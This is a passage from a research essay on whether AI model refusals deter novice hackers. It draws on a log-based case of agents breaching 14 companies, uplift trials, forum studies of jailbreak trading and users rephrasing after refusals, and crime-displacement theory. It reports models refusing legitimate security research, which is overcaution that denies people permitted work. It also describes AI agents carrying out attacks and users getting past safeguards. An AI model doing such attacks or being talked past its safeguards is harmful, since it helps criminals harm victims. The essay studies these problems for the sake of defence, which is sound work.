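The fifth case has much better evidence, because the attacker's instructions to the AI survived and the findings do not depend on what a suspect told the police. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analysed more than 1,000 sessions from a server the attacker had taken over. He used Anthropic's Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex. Both are agents, which can write and run programs as well as answer questions.

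The evidence supports describing the attacker as unskilled. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that his instructions were vague and full of typing errors, and that Claude provided all the code. Researchers learned that he was a young man because he had asked the same agent to edit his CV. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes their conclusion that he often left Claude to fill in the gaps, from finding weaknesses to collecting the data. He reached at least 14 companies this way. His attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed, and the logs do not show that he made any money from the stolen data.

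This is also the only one of the five cases with a count of safeguard responses. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, so at most about 1% of the sessions contained a block. Help Net Security reports that most of the blocks came when he asked how to profit from the data. He had already stolen it by then, and he eventually got a list of suggestions.

Without the agents, the attacker would probably have achieved very little, so earlier and firmer refusals could have prevented most of the harm. But they would also have obstructed legitimate security work. OALABS Research was blocked several times while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs. Its editor argues against stricter safeguards for this reason, and doubts that even people can reliably distinguish legitimate work from real hacking. The attacker used models at least a generation behind the newest ones, which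 may have made refusals rarer.

A ban would have worked badly too, because he was using Claude through the account of a software developer whose server he had copied. It would have cut off his access for a while, but the company would have questioned the innocent developer.

OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* describes another person who seems to have started with little skill, a 26-year-old who allegedly taught himself to hack with chatbots. He tried to delete his own arrest warrants from police databases and later cost a gaming website more than 200,000 baht. This report is also an AI-generated summary and gives no details of what he knew beforehand or what the chatbots told him.

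### Trials with novices

Individual cases cannot show what the person would have done without a model. Trials can estimate this by giving a model to some participants and comparing them with others who don't have one.

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with different amounts of technical experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. From this and a review of published work, the researchers concluded that AI could help both skilled and unskilled attackers at certain stages, especially in deceiving people.

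The research organisation RAND later ran a much larger trial on lower-skilled attackers, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete attack on a practice system.

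AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished the chains. Almost nobody completed the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical participants. Most estimates of uplift, including those for speed, were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

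The lack of significance does not show that AI was useless to novices. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. Even if all 157 participants had been novices and half of them had finished the easiest chain, the two groups would have had to differ by about 16 points for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The trial divided its participants by skill, so each comparison involved fewer people and, at similar completion rates, would have needed a larger difference.

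Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This makes refusals harder to design, because a beginner's first questions are often general ones that a student might also ask, and there is least reason to refuse those.

Half of the participants with AI (about 39 people, if the groups were equal in size) had at least one query refused, and 40% of those (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made participants less efficient, so the trial measured the uplift from models with safeguards on. The small effect could mean that the models had little help to give, or that the safeguards blocked some of the help they could have given. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a third group using the same models without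 safeguards.

Another trial, reported in *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, used simpler tasks and found a clearer effect. The researchers designed eight tasks that a "script kiddie" (hackers' slang for a beginner who relies on other people's programs) might realistically attempt, and asked experts to check the steps in each. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those who had code from a language model got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the true gain could be slight or nearly two steps.

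When Che and colleagues analysed the effect task by task, it was no longer significant. They estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a random participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be luck, since people who do badly on one task tend to do somewhat better on the next.

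Che and colleagues also tested ten models from mid-2025 and found that they rarely refused during the tasks, even when they recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most wrote complete, working code. Refusals therefore held back much less help than they could have.

Competition results, by contrast, suggest that AI helps experienced hackers more than beginners. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking practice, analysed 1,078 teams in a three-day contest, 120 of which used AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in many ways. University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, an account of research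 on criminal forums, likewise describes AI coding assistants as mostly useful to people who already have skills.

### Results that aged within months

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues ended in January 2026, and the same team soon found that the trial's main result no longer held for newer systems. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote plain instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

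The people in the trial had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves. An agent also carries out the work, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. On the harder challenges, a novice had almost no chance of success without AI but is now almost certain to succeed with an agent, at least on a practice system with no one defending it. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

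This retest did not involve novices, so it cannot show how many would manage to install the software, choose a target or persist after a failure. Real organisations also have staff who may notice an attack. But the amateur who reached 14 companies overcame these obstacles with an earlier model.

Other measurements suggest that any trial of this kind will date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimates how long a security task, measured by the time a human expert would need, an AI system can complete on its own with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over *t* months, that means growth by a factor of

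*2^(t/4.7)*

The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025. If the pace held, the length of task AI could handle would have grown about tenfold by December 2026, and newer models have beaten the earlier projections. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running uplift trials. It documents solutions including standard libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions, which would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model comes out.

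The potential value of refusals has grown as models have become more capable. In 2025, a novice often could not have used the advice that a model refused to give, but a current agent that doesn't refuse may carry out the entire attack for them.

### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI can see what people ask their models to do, which outside researchers usually cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new tactics or offensive capabilities. It also reported that the models had consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that most of the activity consisted of requests that were innocuous in themselves. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News.

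These statements are about whether a capability is new to the world. A technique that professionals have known for twenty years may still be new to a 15-year-old, so a model can help a beginner a great deal without giving criminals as a whole any new capability. OpenAI's reports offer little evidence on beginners either way. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about scams and covert influence campaigns, and none is about a novice hacker.

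Anthropic goes much further in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic agrees with OpenAI that the attacks relied on familiar methods, but argues that AI now does the work that once required a team, which lowers the skill needed for each campaign.

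Anthropic's main example of a lone operator is a French-speaking political activist who targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. He took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, and built a search service that exposed people linked to a political movement. For a month he ran the campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The company presents him as a low-level activist whom AI raised to a higher class of attacker. However, it does not establish what he could do before, and he built his own tools to find the stolen keys.

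Youth is not a reliable sign of low skill in these reports either. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic also warns that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares their activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* gives the total as 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the sample probably excludes teenagers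 who asked one question, were refused and left.

### The crimes that did not happen

All of this evidence has a selection problem because it comes mostly from people whom safeguards failed to stop. Police arrest someone after an attack, so if a model gave that person criminal help, any safeguards had already failed. If a refusal persuades a teenager to give up, there is no victim, police file or news story.

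Arrests cannot show how well refusals work. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers ask a model for help with an attack. The model refuses 950 of them and helps the other 50, who carry out their attacks, and police catch five. The refusals prevented 950 attacks if everyone refused would have attacked with the model's help and gave up without it, but they prevented none if those teenagers were only curious and would never have attacked anyone. Police would make the same five arrests in both cases.

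The known failures are not a fair sample of all failures, either. The boy in the Kaikatsu Club case publicised his attack while it was happening, and the amateur with 14 victims left his logs on someone else's server. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos security team studied other chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and found hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models, which companies keep under their own control. More careful offenders leave less for researchers to find, so the true number of failures is certainly higher than the known number. Press coverage may skew the sample further, because a teenager who used ChatGPT makes a better story than one who used a ten-year-old program.

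A company's count of refusals does not solve the problem, because it includes students, security professionals and people testing the model's limits, and it cannot show what any of them did next. The great advantage of trials over arrest data is that they record people who fail or give up. But trial participants are volunteers attacking practice systems with permission, so they have little reason to lose interest after a refusal and nothing to fear from the police.

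Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. They also want developers and security analysts to build a shared database that links misuse of AI models to malicious activity elsewhere. If the database included refused requests, and protected the many innocent people who make them, researchers could check how often a refusal preceded an attack by the same person.

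## Refusals as added effort

After a refusal, a user can give up, reword the request, or look for a jailbreak, which is an input designed to make a model give answers its safeguards should block. How many people refusals stop depends partly on how long users are willing to keep trying.

### The cost of persisting

Suppose that each attempt costs a user *c* in time and trouble and succeeds with probability *p*. (In the earlier formula for deterrence, *p* was the chance of punishment.) He will need 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of success is

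*c / p*

and he persists only while the benefit he expects is greater than that.

If, for illustration, an attempt to get around a refusal takes ten minutes and half of all attempts succeed, getting an answer takes 20 minutes on average. If better safeguards cut the success rate to one in twenty, it takes 200 minutes. A bored teenager who would spend an hour on a prank will not spend more than three, but a committed offender who expects to make thousands of pounds will.

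Some users will succeed sooner than average. A teenager who tries for an hour has time for six attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, he has a 98% chance of at least one success. If stronger safeguards cut the success rate to one in twenty, he still has a 26% chance, so they would stop about three in four such teenagers.

Account bans add further to the time needed. If each attempt carries a 10% risk of a ban and a new account takes an hour to set up, bans add an average of six minutes per attempt. The expected time to succeed then rises from 200 minutes to 320.

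The benefit also depends on the user's alternatives. If he could download a working script in half an hour, a chatbot can save him at most that half hour, and he has no reason to spend 200 minutes trying to get around its refusals. A refusal may then end the conversation quickly without preventing a crime.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turn similar reasoning into a procedure for AI companies. A company first recruits a red team, people who try to get round its safeguards, and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It adds time for account bans, which a separate team assesses. It then compares the total with an estimate of how much time novices would be willing to spend, to work out how much misuse the safeguards would discourage.

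Suppose users are willing to spend an hour on average, with many giving up within minutes and a few continuing for several hours. If their patience follows an exponential distribution, about 72% would persist if refusals added 20 minutes of work, but fewer than 4% would persist if they added 200. Those who persisted would be the most determined users, so harm would probably fall by a smaller percentage than the number of people who persist.

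The estimate of patience is the weak point for young hackers. Clymer and colleagues base it partly on surveys of experts, and they focus on people who want to cause large-scale harm. They count something as a misuse attempt only if it would take a novice more than two weeks. Their estimate is therefore a poor guide to how long a 14-year-old who is angry about a game would keep trying.

### What the calculation leaves out

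The formula treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but people learn from their attempts. Some get better at wording their requests, which raises *p*. Others learn that their chances are worse than they had thought, which explains why people give up. If users knew *p* from the start and thought the first attempt worthwhile, the tenth would look just as worthwhile, because the odds would be the same. In practice, they start out hopeful and lose hope as they are refused, probably faster if the model refuses consistently than if it sometimes complies.

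Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, other users only have to find and copy it. The company can then detect and block the method, so the effort that refusals add depends on how long a jailbreak lasts as well as how hard it was to discover.

Finally, some people enjoy trying. If an attempt costs *c* but gives the user enjoyment worth *g*, the net cost of success is

*(c − g) / p*

When *g* is greater than *c*, a hacker will keep trying however small his chance of success. This could be true of young hackers, many of whom get involved to prove themselves or complete a challenge. They may enjoy trying to get past a safeguard that would bore someone impatient for a result.

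### Three years of forum posts

Hackers discuss their successes and frustrations with AI on forums, and these discussions give some idea of how much trouble safeguards cause them. The largest study of these discussions so far is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". (Vibe coding means having an AI model write a program from plain instructions, with little attention to the code itself.) They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

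The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics, and a language model picked out the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. Without the random samples, the results would have been misleading, because the language model tended to select long, detailed threads about coding with AI, which were only a small part of what forum members discussed.

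Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had used jailbroken chatbots successfully to learn hacking or build working tools. People who could already program found ordinary chatbots more useful, mostly for routine code and often in lawful jobs or hobbies. They knew what to ask for and could find mistakes in the output. Beginners struggled with both, and found ready-made scripts more useful than writing their own with AI.

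Jailbreaks also became harder to find. Forum members had some early successes, but by late 2024 many were frustrated. Working methods for the main chatbots were scarce, and most lasted only a few days or a week. This limits the benefit of sharing them, because a beginner who finds a month-old post will probably have to start again.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help even when individuals can get around them fairly easily, because the added effort and expense hinder large-scale criminal use. They compare this to earlier police action against online criminal services, which made crime more expensive even though new services seemed to keep replacing those shut down.

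It is unclear how much refusals hinder large operations, since someone who sends thousands of requests can use one jailbreak for all of them. If finding a new jailbreak takes 200 minutes and each one lasts a week, a year's supply would take about 173 hours of work, which a profitable business could pay someone to do. Unreliability may be the bigger problem, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for an automated service that breaks down every week.

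The forums contain one sign that safeguards create a barrier, at least for images. Sellers charged for fake nude pictures of real women made with jailbroken or poorly protected models, which suggests that many customers could not easily make the pictures themselves. Hughes and colleagues propose that researchers track these prices to measure how well safeguards work. If safeguards improved and demand stayed the same, prices should rise.

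### The first half of 2026

AI coding tools improved quickly around the beginning of 2026, so the researchers extended their collection to 10 July, which brought it to 175,290 threads. They read 575 of these to see what had changed.

The main change was that forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, as the software industry was doing. They still used it mostly for ordinary programming in support of illegal businesses, and much less for attack tools. Newcomers complained that they could not get useful results without expertise. Others finished a project with AI but could not make money from it.

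Jailbreaks remained a major topic on the forums, but the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues took this as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were working fairly well. In the formula, *p* had probably fallen and *c* had probably risen, because an elaborate method takes longer to set up. The forums had also attracted more swindlers who sold access to Claude that they did not have, so a beginner looking for an easy way round a refusal risked losing money as well as time.

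### Company and identity

Refusals affect only what a beginner can learn from a model, and knowledge is only part of what he wants. Hughes and colleagues found that new forum members valued company and a sense of identity as much as the knowledge itself. Many disliked the idea of talking to a chatbot instead of a person. When forum owners added chatbots or members posted AI-written replies, others objected, and one explained that "I come here for human interaction". (The researchers altered the wording of posts to protect the people who wrote them.)

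Even the excitement about criminal chatbots was largely social. Members speculated about what these products might do, asked for free access and showed each other that the chatbots would talk about illegal subjects. The researchers compare this to other ways newcomers act the part of a hacker, such as installing an operating system that professionals use for security testing. Doing so helps them feel that they belong but has little to do with carrying out a crime.

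This finding supports the view that beginners learn from other people, and suggests that a chatbot would be a poor substitute for a hacking community even if it never refused anything. But people go to forums for company, so somebody who prefers to learn alone with a chatbot has less reason to join one. The study was therefore more likely to find sociable beginners than solitary ones.

The forums also affect the reward for using AI, because members respect skill. Experienced members mocked some of the people who posted malware they had made with a chatbot. Some members thought using AI was lazy and a crutch for people without talent, while others argued that using it well took real knowledge. A teenager who wants status might therefore gain little from an AI-written tool. He could gain more by showing that he had got past a safeguard, because some members regarded that as a hacking skill.

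### A closer look at 163 conversations

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, reached broadly similar conclusions from a much smaller collection. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, and searched its records from January to July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads, from which they kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people.

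Dupont and colleagues' sources included forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, whereas anybody can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. They rated about 40% of the conversations as showing little technical knowledge of AI and 32% as showing a lot. Their study therefore provides better evidence about experienced offenders but less evidence about beginners.

Despite the greater expertise, criminal use of AI was still driven by curiosity and experiment. A small group of innovators was trying out ideas, and they saw more promise in scams and fraud than in malware. Dupont and colleagues explain the slow progress with a theory of how innovations spread, in which people hear about something new, form an opinion of it, try it, and then adopt or reject it. They add that criminals face obstacles that lawful businesses do not, including safeguards. Getting round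 safeguards was among the most common themes the researchers recorded, at 12.8% of the total.

Distrust was another obstacle. Many of the chatbots advertised to criminals were of little value or were scams, and forum members suspected that some contained hidden code to steal from users. A hacker refused by a mainstream model therefore couldn't be sure that a criminal product would work or that its seller wouldn't rob him, and each bad experience would lead him to expect more trouble from the next attempt.

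Some members were also afraid of being watched. They believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one advised others to treat every new chat as if "you have been summoned to the police station". Unlike the added effort of a refusal, this fear may deter people even when the model would have answered. It was a minor theme, at 3.2% of the total, and the people who raised it were experienced, whereas young offenders tend to think that the police are not interested in them.

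The two studies differ somewhat on beginners. Most of the skilled hackers quoted by Dupont and colleagues doubted that a novice could do much with AI, but one who used AI himself found the prospect frightening and wrote that "it democratises crime". Others wondered whether they were sceptical because they wanted to believe their jobs were safe. Experienced hackers have a motive to believe that their skills are still necessary, so their doubts about beginners are not impartial evidence.

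### Do refusals explain the low use of AI?

Both studies show that safeguards slow hackers down. People would not spend months looking for jailbreaks if the models gave them everything they wanted. It is much harder to show that the lost time prevented crimes, because beginners may have made little use of AI for other reasons.

The simplest explanation is that beginners didn't need AI. Ready-made scripts were plentiful, cheap and often free, and beginners could use them without understanding the code. If that is right, they would have ignored AI even if it had never refused a request.

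Some evidence favours this explanation. If refusals had been the main obstacle for beginners, those who obtained an unrestricted chatbot should have done much better, but Hughes and colleagues found that these beginners reported no such success. Demand for uncensored models also seems to have been modest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found only 32 relevant listings among the 16,106 it collected from three forums. However, the unrestricted products were usually weaker than the mainstream models, so beginners may have failed because the better models refused them and the others were not good enough. The forum data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

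Forums also show only part of what hackers do. Open archives don't include private groups, and many young people now meet on Discord and Telegram instead. A hacker who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Dupont and colleagues add that some of the posts they read probably came from security analysts posing as criminals.

Hughes and colleagues make a reasonable case that if beginners were making real gains with AI, the forums would show it even if those beginners didn't post about it. Useful techniques on these forums have usually given rise to a trade in tools, guides and services, because selling a method is often easier than using it. They found almost no such trade in AI tools for hacking. This argument is strong for chatbots that only give advice but weaker for agents, because a person with a capable agent has less need to buy tools or ask for help. For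 example, the amateur who reached 14 companies was discovered through his logs rather than a forum.

Another limitation is that most of the threads predate the wide use of AI agents. The collection ends on 10 July 2026, before the arrests in Seoul that autumn and before the group's alleged leader had started using an agent. Better models give more useful answers, so people will probably put up with more friction to get them. A delay of 200 minutes may be enough to deter people from misusing a weak model, but not an agent that can carry out a whole attack.

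Safeguards add no effort when they fail to detect a harmful request. In the amateur's case, at most about 1% of sessions contained a block. If each session counted as one attempt, *p* would be about 0.99, and the expected effort needed to succeed would be almost the same as with no safeguards.

The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the research by Hughes and colleagues claims more than the forum evidence supports. It says that safeguards on the major chatbots are having significant effects in reducing harm, but the researchers studied what people wrote on forums and did not count victims or attacks. Ben Collier, one of the three researchers, was more careful in the same announcement, saying that AI was not bringing cybercriminals real benefits "as far as we can tell".

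### What people do after a refusal

Forum members are unusually determined, and most people who meet a refusal have never visited a hacking forum. Chat logs record more directly how these people react. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed 354,127 English-language conversations from two public collections, covering 15 models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer one that is almost identical. Kireyev used this like a natural experiment, comparing what users did next in the two cases to estimate how much of the difference was due to the refusal and how much to the kind of person who makes such requests.

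The analysis covered conversations whose first request a moderation program had scored as at least slightly risky. The outcome was whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Thirteen combinations of model and user sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

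Many people who stop after a refusal would have stopped anyway. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 14% of users wrote again after a refusal, and that about 28% of the same users would have done so after an answer. The refusal therefore halved the number who continued, but about 72% would have stopped even after getting an answer. A company that counts everyone who stops after a refusal as a success would greatly exaggerate the effect of its safeguards.

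Most people who wrote again still wanted the same thing. Another language model classified 2,651 of their messages, 58% as repeating or rephrasing the request and 20% as applying more pressure, for example with threats or a jailbreak. Only 10% changed the subject, and 8% complained without trying again. If these proportions also hold for the GPT-4 Turbo conversations, about one refusal in nine led to another attempt in the same chat.

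The true number of further attempts is certainly higher, because a user who closed the chat and started a new one counted as having left. In the GPT-4 Turbo sample, 93% of conversations came from users who appeared more than once. A sample of GPT-3.5 users had so many persistent users that refusals seemed to increase the number of further messages, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev describes a refusal as "friction to push past rather than a stopping cue" for such users.

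Persistence also depended on who was asking. On the same website, refusals by the same version of GPT-4o reduced further conversation by 7.6 points in one sample of users and 2.9 points in another. This fits the persistence formula, in which people's responses to the same obstacle depend on their patience and how much they stand to benefit. An average over all users therefore can't establish the effect on teenage hackers. The two collections came from free research websites that attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, which dated from 2023 to 2025. Many of the requests were for violent or sexual fiction rather than help with a crime.

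People with a goal seem to persist longer. Some participants in RAND's trial followed up several times after a refusal, but giving up would have meant failing the task.

How a chatbot refuses may influence whether people come back. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people a total of 3,840 chatbot replies and asked for their reactions to each, including how frustrated they were and how willing they would be to use the chatbot again. General information without usable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Reactions were almost the same whether the researchers had told participants to imagine a harmless purpose or a malicious one. But participants were playing a part, and their frustration ratings don't show whether they would give up the idea or only stop using that chatbot.

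*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) looks at people who turned to chatbots for mental-health support. Some users came to accept the refusal, and others abandoned the system. One person switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused them, which would look the same as giving up in ChatGPT's logs.

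## Where blocked users go

Switching from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal is an example of what criminologists call displacement, in which a blocked offence shifts to another time, place, target, method, offence type or offender. If every refused user could find equally good help elsewhere within a minute, refusals would prevent very little crime.

A refusal can also reduce crime beyond the places or methods it targets, an effect called diffusion of benefits. A teenager turned down by one chatbot, for example, may assume that the others would refuse too and never try them.

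### Six forms of displacement

Guerette (2009) describes five forms of displacement in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police. Some lists add a sixth, in which a new offender takes over from one who is in prison or has stopped. Guerette calls this replacement, because he reserves "displacement" for changes people make so they can keep offending.

| What changes | Offline example | AI example |
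|---|---|---|
| Time | A burglar waits until the police patrol has left | A boy waits for his week's suspension to end and asks again |
| Place | A drug dealer moves to the next street | A user takes his request to a rival chatbot |
| Target | A thief turns from new cars to older ones without alarms | A pupil gives up on the school network and goes after a classmate's gaming account |
| Method | A burglar finds the back alley gated and breaks in at the front | A player pays a booter because the model won't write him an attack tool |
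| Offence type | A robber takes up shoplifting | A would-be hacker sells concert tickets that do not exist |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over a jailed dealer's corner | A beginner drops out and a more skilled friend carries out the attack |

Shifts in place and method matter most when AI models block users. The two are hard to tell apart because a user who switches to a rival chatbot changes both where they ask and which tool they use.

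Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one would have done, and malign when it does more. If a pupil gives up on breaking into his school's records and pays for a ten-minute booter attack instead, he still commits an offence, but a much less damaging one. Displacement would be malign if a refusal sent a curious teenager from a chatbot to a forum where an extortion group was recruiting.

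### Putting a number on it

The standard measure is the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*. It compares the change in crime in a nearby area with the change in the treated area, after allowing for the general trend:

*WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) / (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)*

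*T* is the number of crimes in the treated area, *D* the number in the nearby area, and *C* the number in a control area that neither the measure nor displaced crime should affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the measure began.

Suppose an AI company tightens its safeguards, and harmful requests on its strict service fall from 1,000 a month to 600. Requests on a lax rival rise from 200 to 300, and those on a third service, the control, stay at 1,000. Relative to the control, requests rose by 0.1 on the lax service (from 0.2 to 0.3) and fell by 0.4 on the strict one (from 1.0 to 0.6), so

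*WDQ = 0.1 / −0.4 = −0.25*

A quarter of the lost requests moved to the lax service, leaving a net fall of 300. A quotient below −1 would mean that displacement had more than cancelled the reduction, and a positive one would mean that requests had fallen on the lax service too.

Guerette gives a real example of a positive quotient, from a housing area in Lancashire, England, where police and other agencies tried better lighting, fencing, stricter enforcement and youth work. Recorded crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 around it, but rose slightly in the control area, from 308 to 318. Guerette reports a quotient of 0.41, but these counts give 0.26. Either way, the surrounding area benefited too, and the project prevented about 131 crimes in all.

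The calculation is harder to apply to chatbots. In Lancashire, researchers could draw a ring around the treated streets and expect most displaced crime to fall inside it. Online, every alternative is equally close, and some leave no records. Suppose another 200 users in the invented case had downloaded models to their own computers, where nobody counts requests. Three quarters of the reduction would then have moved elsewhere, but the quotient would still be −0.25.

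It is also hard to find a control, because any chatbot similar enough to share the strict service's general trend is one its blocked users might move to. The quotient also has no margin of error of its own, and when the strict service barely changes, the calculation divides by a number close to zero, so chance can produce almost any result.

### How often crime moves

Offline, situational prevention displaces crime less often than critics used to assume. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations with 572 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. They found displacement in 146 checks (26%) and diffusion in 152 (27%). In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare amounts, less crime tended to move nearby than was prevented.

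Later reviews searched the literature more systematically and pooled effect sizes as well as counting results. They reached much the same conclusion, that benefits are at least as likely to spread as crime is to move.

The reassuring results in these reviews are stronger evidence about burglars and car thieves than about chatbot users. Almost half of the 572 checks were for crime moving to another place. Only 49 were for a change of method, which would include switching from a chatbot to a booter, and 11 of those found one. Guerette also warns that evaluators may miss displaced crime when offenders turn to offences that are hard to detect, and gives internet fraud as an example.

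The reasons crime doesn't move elsewhere are more useful for understanding AI refusals than the averages are. According to Guerette, displacement depends on how motivated the offender is, how familiar he is with the alternatives, and whether suitable opportunities are nearby. Career criminals and people who want money are more likely to look for another way. Opportunists tend to stop, as do people who act on emotion, once the situation that provoked them has passed. Offenders also prefer targets and techniques similar to those they already know, because learning new ones takes effort and carries unknown risks.

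Unfamiliar territory hinders offenders less online than on the street. A burglar who moves to a new town has to learn its streets and escape routes, but someone who can use one chatbot already knows how to use the others.

When the authorities close a shop known for selling alcohol to minors, Guerette doubts that its young customers will buy it elsewhere, because most other shops refuse minors and the customers may not know which ones don't. That argument works only if most shops refuse. Similarly, a chatbot's refusals prevent more crime when rival companies' chatbots refuse the same requests.

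### The British gas case

Evidence from suicide suggests that people who lose access to one method do not always switch to another. Annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) attributes the fall to the gradual removal of carbon monoxide from the public gas supply. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

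About 2,290 of the suicides in 1963 involved gas and about 3,430 involved other methods. If nearly all of the 3,693 suicides in 1975 involved other methods, suicides by those methods had increased by about 260. Even if all of those additional deaths were people who would otherwise have used gas, they would offset only about 12% of the fall in gas suicides.

Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should also be able to prevent crime. But in Scotland and the Netherlands, suicide rates rose while gas was becoming safer. *Crime as Opportunity* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1989) examined whether that rise had hidden a benefit from safer gas or came from people switching methods.

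The British case is a better guide to what the whole AI industry could achieve than to what one company could. The change in the gas supply eventually reached every home, so nobody could get the old gas from a different supplier. When one company trains its chatbot to refuse, users can still try other companies' chatbots.

### What happened when booters closed

Booters are a much closer test. Their customers are mostly young and inexperienced, a subscription costs a few dollars, and when one site closes, customers can switch to another. Researchers can also count the attacks, which they can rarely do for other kinds of cybercrime.

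Researchers count booter attacks with honeypots. In many of these attacks, the booter sends small requests to badly configured computers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The computers then send much larger replies to the victim. Honeypots are set up to look like these computers, and when a booter tries to use one, the honeypot records the victim's address. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted an attack when any honeypot received more than five packets aimed at the same victim, and treated the attack as over after 15 minutes without further packets.

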